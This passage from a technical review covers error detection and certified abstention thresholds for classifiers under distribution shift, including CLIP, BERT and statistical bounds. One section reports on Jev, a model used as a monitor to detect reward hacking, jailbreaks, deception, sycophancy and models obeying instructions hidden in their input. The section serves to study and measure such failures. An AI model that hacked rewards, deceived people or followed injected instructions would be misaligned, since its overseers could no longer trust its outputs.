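An error predictor that used only the image was worse than the MSP on both datasets. On ImageNet, adding the predicted class provided most of the gain, probably because the list of classes never changed and the network could learn which ones CLIP tends to confuse. On CC12M, the predictor needed the alternatives as input.

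These gains depend on labelled images from the dataset where the operator will use CLIP, and much less of what ViLU learns about CLIP's errors carries over to new tasks. Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU on CC12M alone and tested it on 12 other datasets. They write that it beat the MSP on all 12, but their table shows it doing worse on four (CIFAR-10, food, textures and cars). The average false-positive rate fell only from 70.5% to 68.6%.

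CLIP classified only 35.8% of the satellite images correctly, so even with a perfect confidence score, an operator would have to reject almost two thirds of them to avoid errors. Someone with enough labelled images to train ViLU might do better to use them to train a more accurate classifier.

### Probabilistic embeddings: comparing images with images

Lin and colleagues' method does not need labelled errors. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) describes how CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate, narrow regions of the shared space, so the distance between an image and a class name may reflect this separation as well as how well the two match. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the image with other images.

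They first collect labelled images of each class and reduce their vectors to 128 dimensions with PCA. They then fit a normal distribution to each class. For a new image, they compute its density under each distribution and divide the density for CLIP's predicted class by the sum for all classes. This gives a number $s_d$ between 0 and 1, which they average with the MSP:

$$s(x) = \frac{s_{\text{MSP}} + s_d}{2}$$

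Say CLIP calls the Eskimo dog a husky with an MSP of 0.80. If the image looks much more like the labelled Eskimo dogs and $s_d$ is 0.10, the confidence falls to 0.45.

With the CLIP network ViT-B/32, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.807 to 0.875 on ImageNet and from 0.633 to 0.964 on satellite images. ViLU did slightly better on ImageNet with the same network, but it learned from labelled errors. About ten labelled images per class were enough for Lin and colleagues' method to beat the others they tested on ImageNet.

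The normal distributions form a second classifier, which explains the large gain on satellite images. The score $s_d$ is the probability that this classifier would assign to CLIP's answer if all classes were equally common. On tasks where CLIP performs poorly, a classifier built from labelled images may be much more accurate, so its disagreement with CLIP is a good sign of an error. As with ViLU, the operator might gain more by using the labelled images to improve the predictions.

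Some of the paper's baseline figures are unreliable. It reports identical MSP results for CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP, which are different models, on three datasets, so at least one set must be wrong. The CLIP ViT-B/32 baseline on ImageNet is more reliable because it almost exactly matches the one Lafon and colleagues report.

Lin and colleagues also tested the score under distribution shift by fitting the distributions to ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying them to three ImageNet variants. The simpler version of their method ignores correlations between dimensions. TrustVLM, an earlier method, compares an image with the average image vector of its predicted class.

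| Error AUROC, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.761 |
| TrustVLM | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.643 |
| Probabilistic embeddings, simpler version | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.703 |
| Probabilistic embeddings, full version | 0.862 | 0.825 | 0.688 |

The full version gained almost 5 points on the fresh photographs of ImageNetV2 but only 1 point on corrupted images. On ImageNet-A, it was 7 points worse than the MSP. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit of scores that rely on example images. The simpler version performed better on corrupted images and ImageNet-A, perhaps because it had fitted the ordinary photographs less closely.

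Heng and Soh's delta scores need labelled errors. On CLIP, they usually helped under distribution shifts they had not been fitted to.

### FailSAE: separating kinds of failure

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to detect errors and identify their causes. Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Some directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as an acoustic guitar or a monarch butterfly.

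FailSAE takes the vectors for all parts of an image from a late layer of CLIP's image network. Its autoencoder represents these vectors with 49,152 directions. FailSAE averages each direction's activation over the image and keeps the 300 strongest. A second network then classifies the prediction as correct, an ID error, an OOD error or an adversarial error. Ma and colleagues train the autoencoder, then the second network, and then both together to make the directions more useful for finding errors.

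The training data must include labelled errors of all three kinds. "OOD" here means images artificially altered with speckle noise, blur, spatter or a change in colour saturation. Adversarial errors come from images with deliberately altered pixels or patches. A changed image counts as an error only if CLIP misclassifies it.

When Ma and colleagues combined the three kinds of error into one, FailSAE's error AUROC was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. The best competing method reached 0.917, 0.806 and 0.776, but the comparison did not include the MSP or ViLU. On three other vision-language networks, FailSAE's AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.705 to 0.750.

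Sorting errors by cause was harder. On CIFAR-10, FailSAE put 88.0% of predictions in the right group, but the average F1 score over the four groups was only 0.666. The many correct predictions probably raised the 88.0% figure.

These tests did not include unfamiliar shifts. Ma and colleagues built the test set from different images but used a process similar to the one for the training set, so the results do not show whether FailSAE would detect errors on sketches or under a new kind of corruption. FailSAE also takes only the image as input, without the predicted class or the class list. If an operator deleted the correct name from the list, CLIP's answer would become wrong but FailSAE's output would not change.

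Knowing the cause of an error can help correct it. For suspected patch attacks, Ma and colleagues moved a mask across the image until FailSAE rated the prediction as correct with high confidence, then used CLIP to classify the masked image. This corrected 81.2% of the errors that patch attacks caused on ImageNet.

### Selective question answering

Research on abstention under shift in language models began with question answering. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained the language model BERT to answer a question by selecting words from a given passage. Any stretch of text in the passage is a possible answer, so the class list changes with every input, as it can with CLIP.

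Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a dataset the designer had not seen, such as one built from news stories. The designer also had a small sample from a third dataset. The results were averaged over 20 pairings of the unseen dataset and the sampled one.

They found that BERT was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a single MSP threshold accepted too many of its answers to them compared with its answers to SQuAD questions. To correct this, they trained a calibrator, a simple model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the third dataset.

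The table shows the highest coverage at which the accepted answers were 80% or 90% accurate.

| Confidence score | Uses the third dataset | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | Yes | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | No | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both | Yes | 56.1% | 29.4% |
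| Agreement between dropout runs | No | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| MSP averaged over 30 dropout runs | No | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect score, original BERT | No | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on examples of one shift helped it handle another. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better without any of those examples, but required running BERT 30 times. Agreement between the runs was a much worse score than their average.

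Kamath and colleagues considered a perfect outlier detector too conservative for this task. It would accept only the SQuAD half of the questions, and this 50% coverage is less than the calibrator reached at 80% accuracy. Better confidence scores could still have improved the results considerably. On product reviews, by contrast, the newer delta scores improved on the MSP only slightly.

### Jev: when the question does not fit the label

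Some language models classify the behaviour of other AI systems. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers written questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked it to detect ten kinds of failure in 7,193 examples from five small language models. They typically asked whether a response showed a certain behaviour, then briefly described that behaviour. The correct answers mostly came from the automatic scorers of existing benchmarks.

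Jev's probability of "yes" separated failures from acceptable behaviour with a median AUROC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks. The error AUROC is a different measure, of how well Jev's confidence in its verdicts separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question, that confidence is the distance between the probability and 0.5, so probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 give equal confidence.

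| Kind of failure | Error AUROC of Jev's confidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task) | 0.878 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with harmful requests) | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

Confidence usually helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Keeping the more confident half of the verdicts raised the median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3%. On social bias, however, wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than right ones, and the most confident tenth of the verdicts were all wrong.

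Guo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the question and the label. The social-bias benchmarks compare two texts that a model wrote about people of different gender or race. A pair is labeled "biased" if the texts differ in a way that fits a stereotype, but the question was whether the AI was misbehaving. In one benchmark, every prompt told the model to make clear which of two people was more competent, so almost every pair showed a difference. Jev might reasonably treat that difference as the model following its instructions.

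This can give wrong verdicts higher confidence than right ones. Suppose five pairs of texts all have the label "biased", and Jev gives "yes" probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.65. The first three verdicts are wrong and the last two are right. The wrong verdicts are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 away from 0.5, while the right ones are only 0.10 and 0.15 away. The error AUROC is 0, so a stricter confidence threshold would remove the correct verdicts first.

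Jev's actual probabilities followed a similar pattern. About 90% of the social-bias examples had a positive label, but Jev's average probability was only 35%. This result is tentative because there were few examples, and only two of the four social-bias benchmarks had at least five examples of each label.

Part of the problem was that Jev's threshold for answering "yes" was too high. In the benchmark about competence, its probabilities still usually ranked biased pairs above the others (AUROC 0.886), so a lower threshold would have corrected many verdicts.

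In another benchmark, the mismatch reversed the ranking. Guo and colleagues asked Jev whether a model had followed an instruction hidden in its input, such as an order to decide whether a message was spam. The benchmark's label was positive only if the model also got the hidden task right. The model followed the hidden instruction in 293 of 300 cases but often got the answer wrong. Jev's AUROC was 0.231 against the original labels. Jev separated the two groups almost perfectly when the labels recorded only whether the model followed the instruction, although only seven examples were negative.

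The best possible confidence score is the probability that $f(x) = y$, so it depends on what $y$ means. If the label measures something other than what the classifier is asked to predict, the classifier can be confident and correct on its task but wrong according to the label. We can't detect this mismatch from the classifier's output alone. The same problem occurs with CLIP when a class name means something different from the dataset's label.

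Labelled examples can reveal the mismatch, but fitting a score to them helps only if the labels measure the intended behaviour. One benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's opinion, instead labelled whether the answer was incorrect. Giving Jev the true answer raised its AUROC on those labels from 0.540 to 0.941. When Guo and colleagues relabelled the examples by whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the true answer lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

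## Can an error rate be guaranteed when the data may shift?

An operator with a good ranking of predictions still has to choose a threshold. *ShiftGuard* trains a CIFAR-10 classifier and ranks its predictions by the entropy of the softmax output. The error rate was 0.16% among the most confident half of the test predictions, 3.12% among the most confident 90%, and 7.08% overall. An operator who wants at most 5% of accepted predictions to be wrong needs labelled examples to find the threshold.

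The simplest approach is to take the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate on those examples at or below 5%. The true selective risk will often be above 5%, however, because a finite sample can by chance contain unusually few errors above some thresholds, and this approach tends to pick those thresholds. A guarantee therefore needs a safety margin.

### How to certify a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to compute such a margin for a neural network's confidence score. The procedure has five steps:

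1. Set aside labelled calibration examples from the same distribution as future inputs. The classifier and the score must be final before anyone uses them.
2. Choose a set of candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted examples, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$. Then find the highest selective risk that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tested.
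5. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, pick the one with the highest coverage.

The bound in the third step is the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

If a threshold accepts 100 examples without an error and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3%. Therefore, 100 examples are too few to certify a 2% target, even with no errors.

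The fourth step is necessary because each bound has a chance of being wrong. With 100 thresholds and a 5% chance of failure for each, at least one bound would probably fail. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tested keeps the chance of any failure below $\delta$. Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer thresholds by repeatedly halving the range, so 5,000 calibration images require 13 tests.

For target error rates from 1% to 6% on CIFAR-10, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the target each time. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a 5% target allowed 48.8% coverage and a 2% target allowed 25.9%.

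However, their reported bounds look too tight for the 99.9% confidence they state. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted about 3,911 calibration images, of which about 31 were misclassified. Their formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but they report 0.99%. The thresholds did well on the test images, but the calibration counts don't support the guarantee.

### ShiftGuard: what a weaker score costs

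*ShiftGuard* applies the same idea to five scores from one ResNet-18 with 92.92% accuracy. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of its predicted class, and two other scores combine signals with logistic regression. With 21 candidate thresholds per score and three calibration sizes, there are 315 rules. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once, *ShiftGuard* allows each bound a failure probability of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%.

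The table gives each score's error AUROC and the share of test images it accepted at a 5% target. A dash means no threshold passed.

| Score | Error AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Distance | 0.8224 | – | – | 61.96% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
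| All three | 0.8814 | – | 67.67% | 80.61% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse and lowered the certified coverage. With 1,000 calibration images, 2.05% of the predictions accepted using entropy were wrong. The three-signal score accepted fewer images, and 2.21% of its accepted predictions were wrong.

With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the three-signal score could be certified. To certify a 5% target under the corrected bound, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images if none is misclassified, and at least 220 if one is. The MSP accepted 178 without an error, which gave a bound of 4.80%. The three-signal score tends to put more errors near the top of its ranking. Among its 5,000 most trusted test predictions, 34 were wrong, compared with 8 for entropy.

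The correction also explains why the observed error rates were so far below 5%. At the chosen threshold, entropy accepted 846 calibration images, of which 15 were misclassified. The error rate on these images was therefore 1.8%, but the bound was 4.03%. For the same reason, the system still had to abstain on about 6% of images when the target was 10%, although the classifier's error rate without abstaining was already below the target, at 7.08%.

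These results come from one dataset, one network and one training run, and use a simple distance measure. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted images. Its guarantee applies only to new images from the same distribution as the calibration images.

### Getting more from the same labels

Learn-then-Test, a general framework for certifying settings such as thresholds, offers a correction that requires fewer accepted examples. The operator fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, from strictest to most permissive, and tests each one at the full $\delta$. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence and a 5% target, a threshold can then pass with 59 error-free accepted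 examples instead of 171.

A guarantee for each group of inputs needs more labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many accepted calibration examples each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate. With a target risk of 10% and a true selective risk of 5%, a single group needs 179 examples. With fifty groups, each needs 450 if all the guarantees are to hold together. If the true risk is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. A better confidence score lowers the risk at a given coverage, so it also reduces the number of labels needed.

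### Why the guarantee fails when the mix changes

Suppose an operator has certified a threshold for a 5% target error rate on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. The threshold accepts predictions on 90% of the sharp images, and 1% of those are wrong. It accepts predictions on half of the blurred images, and 15% of those are wrong. Then a new camera sends many more blurred images.

| Images | Before: received | Accepted | Wrong | After: received | Accepted | Wrong |
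|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 9,000 | 8,100 | 81 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 36 |
| Blurred | 1,000 | 500 | 75 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,600 | 156 | 10,000 | 6,600 | 486 |

Selective risk rises from 1.8% to 7.4%, although the classifier behaves exactly as before on each kind of image. More calibration images from the old mixture would only have made the estimate of 1.8% more precise. New classes or new kinds of damage can cause larger failures. They can also change the best threshold a lot, as happened when the new classes changed from CIFAR-10 images to MNIST digits.

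Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested certified thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options. They calibrated on familiar tasks and on two other datasets that stood in for shift, with a 10% error target and 90% confidence. Under new shifts, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests with the MSP, and in 3 to 5 with a learned score that combined several signs of uncertainty. Even without shift, a 90% guarantee would allow two or three failures in 27, so the learned score did fairly well. But Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts and present these counts only as measurements.

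### Reweighting the old labels

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, the old labels can still be useful. Each calibration example gets an importance weight, which is how common such an input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the example, sharp images get a weight of 4/9 and blurred ones a weight of 6. The 156 old errors then count as $81 \times 4/9 + 75 \times 6 = 486$, and the 8,600 accepted images count as 6,600. The weighted risk is 7.4%, the correct value for the new mixture. The operator needs new images to estimate the weights, but they don't have to be labelled.

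Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, build these weights into Learn-then-Test. For a target $\alpha$, their method can certify selective risk by giving each calibration example the loss

$$L'(x,y) = w(x) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accepted and wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if accepted and right} \\ \alpha & \text{if refused.} \end{cases}$$

A refused input counts as $\alpha$, so refusals cannot move the average of $L'$ across the target. The average is therefore at most $\alpha$ if and only if the selective risk on the new data is at most $\alpha$. In the example, the 486 weighted errors plus 5% of the 3,400 weighted refusals come to 656 per 10,000, or 6.6%, so the threshold fails a 5% target.

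The binomial bound no longer applies, because the weighted losses aren't all 0 or 1. Almeida and colleagues instead use a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, example by example, that the risk is below the target. A threshold passes if the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the risk is really above the target.

Rejection sampling, an older alternative, randomly discards calibration examples so that the rest resemble the new data. The binomial bound then applies again, but if the largest weight is 6, only about a sixth of the examples remain.

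In one experiment, Almeida and colleagues set a 5% limit on the share of legitimate bank applications that a fraud detector flagged. They did not test selective risk. They split the data into three groups by credit risk, changing only how common each kind of application was. In the high-risk group, the unweighted method flagged legitimate applications at about twice the target rate. Weighting met the target except in one group, where the rate was about 0.25 percentage points too high, probably because the estimated weights were slightly off. Weighting also missed fewer frauds than rejection sampling.

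### What the weights assume

Image research commonly uses "covariate shift" to mean that the inputs change while the classes stay the same. Reweighting relies on a stricter definition, in which any given input must also have the same chance of each label as before. In the example, the new camera's blurred images must be as hard to classify as the old blurred ones. New classes break this assumption, because an image that would have been labelled a cat may now be labelled a fox.

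The calibration data must also contain every kind of input that the new data contain. If inputs that are common in the new data are rare in the calibration data, a few labels receive much of the total weight. In the example, 500 of the 8,600 accepted images account for 45% of the weighted total, so the bound is much less certain than it would be with 8,600 equally weighted labels.

A second experiment by Almeida and colleagues shows that the error rate can stay above its target when the first assumption fails. They used photographs, sketches, paintings and three other styles of image, and had a classifier return a set of possible labels for each image. The set was supposed to omit the right label at most 10% of the time. They calibrated on all six styles together, then reweighted for one style at a time. The method met the target for only two styles. For the other four, weighting brought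 the error rate closer to 10% but left it too high, even though the calibration data included the same style.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examine how not knowing the weights affects certification. They require a certificate to guarantee both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, since a system could otherwise meet its risk target by answering almost nothing. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method with the exact weights issued 583 certificates, while one that had to estimate them issued 8, and none of the certificates were false. When they moved a question-answering task from Wikipedia passages to news stories, their method certified no threshold. A later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met both requirements.

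*ShiftBench*, a 2026 benchmark, takes a classifier, labelled calibration data and a target distribution. For each group of inputs, it either certifies a minimum positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) or abstains. If a system acts only on positive predictions, positive predictive value equals one minus the selective risk.

*ShiftBench* covers 38 datasets and nine methods. It reports no false certificates in 19,600 trials where the true value was at the limit, which is where false certificates are most likely. This is good evidence that the methods are safe under the benchmark's assumptions, but it also suggests that they are conservative and may often abstain when a group is safe. *ShiftBench* also found that weighted conformal prediction, a popular technique, may certify too readily if its lower bound is used directly as the test.

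### Watching coverage for signs of a shift

An operator who can't certify the new error rate can at least check whether the inputs have changed. Coverage can be measured without labels, and in the camera example it falls from 86% to 66%. If the mix had stayed the same, coverage in a batch of 100 images would typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points, so a 20-point drop would be strong evidence of a shift.

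Bar-Shalom and colleagues use this to detect shift. They choose ten thresholds, with target coverages from 10% to just under 100%, and use unlabelled images from the training distribution to compute a lower bound on coverage at each threshold. They then measure coverage on each new batch, add up the shortfalls below the bounds and raise an alarm if the total is statistically significant.

Checking coverage at several thresholds can reveal a shift that a single threshold would miss. When a ResNet-50 was tested on images from outside ImageNet's classes, coverage stayed above the bound at the 90% level but fell furthest below it at about 40%, so an alarm based only on the 90% threshold would have missed the shift.

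In tests on ImageNet with noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and new classes, the alarm separated shifted from ordinary batches of 50 images with an AUROC above 0.90 on all three networks tested. It is also fast because it stores only the ten thresholds and their bounds. With a million reference images, a check took less than a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for the strongest competing method.

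The alarm responds only when confidence falls. If new inputs receive the same confidence scores as the old ones, coverage doesn't change, even if every prediction is wrong. The alarm can also miss a change in how common the classes are. Saeed and colleagues found that monitors based on confidence or features missed such changes, while comparing the frequencies of the predicted labels with their usual values detected 95% to 99% of them.

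An alarm can also go off when the error rate is still acceptable. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests more directly for a loss of accuracy, without using labels. Any such test depends on its signals still indicating correctness on the new data.

### The limit on guarantees without new labels

No method can guarantee a useful error rate under every possible shift without labels from the new data. Suppose two hospitals send a classifier exactly the same X-rays, but a certain shadow usually means pneumonia at the first hospital and tuberculosis at the second. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" is mostly right at the first and mostly wrong at the second. Without labels, a certification method receives identical data from both hospitals, so it must give both the same result. If it certifies the classifier at the first, it also falsely certifies it at the second, so a method that avoids false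 certificates must certify it at neither.

Unlabelled inputs can show how the features have changed, but certifying an error rate under an unrestricted shift requires a labelled sample of the new data. A better confidence score or a larger calibration set from elsewhere doesn't remove this requirement. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that return sets of labels.

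Assuming that each input keeps the same chance of each label rules out the hospital example, but even that may not be enough for a guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that if an operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify the safe thresholds, however much old labelled data and new unlabelled data it has. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a similar negative result for sets of labels, but that result does not apply when the weights are known. Practical methods therefore add an assumption, for example that the estimated weights are accurate or that they are constant within a few known groups.

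A modest number of new labels can replace these assumptions. If the operator keeps the threshold fixed, only accepted predictions need checking, because selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. To certify a 5% target with 95% confidence, a random sample of 59 accepted predictions is enough if all of them are right. If the true risk is 2%, a sample of that size will probably contain an error. A sample of 234 can contain up to six errors and still certify the target, which gives it about an 80% chance of passing. The certificate covers only the distribution the sample came from, so the operator has to repeat the check if the data shift again.
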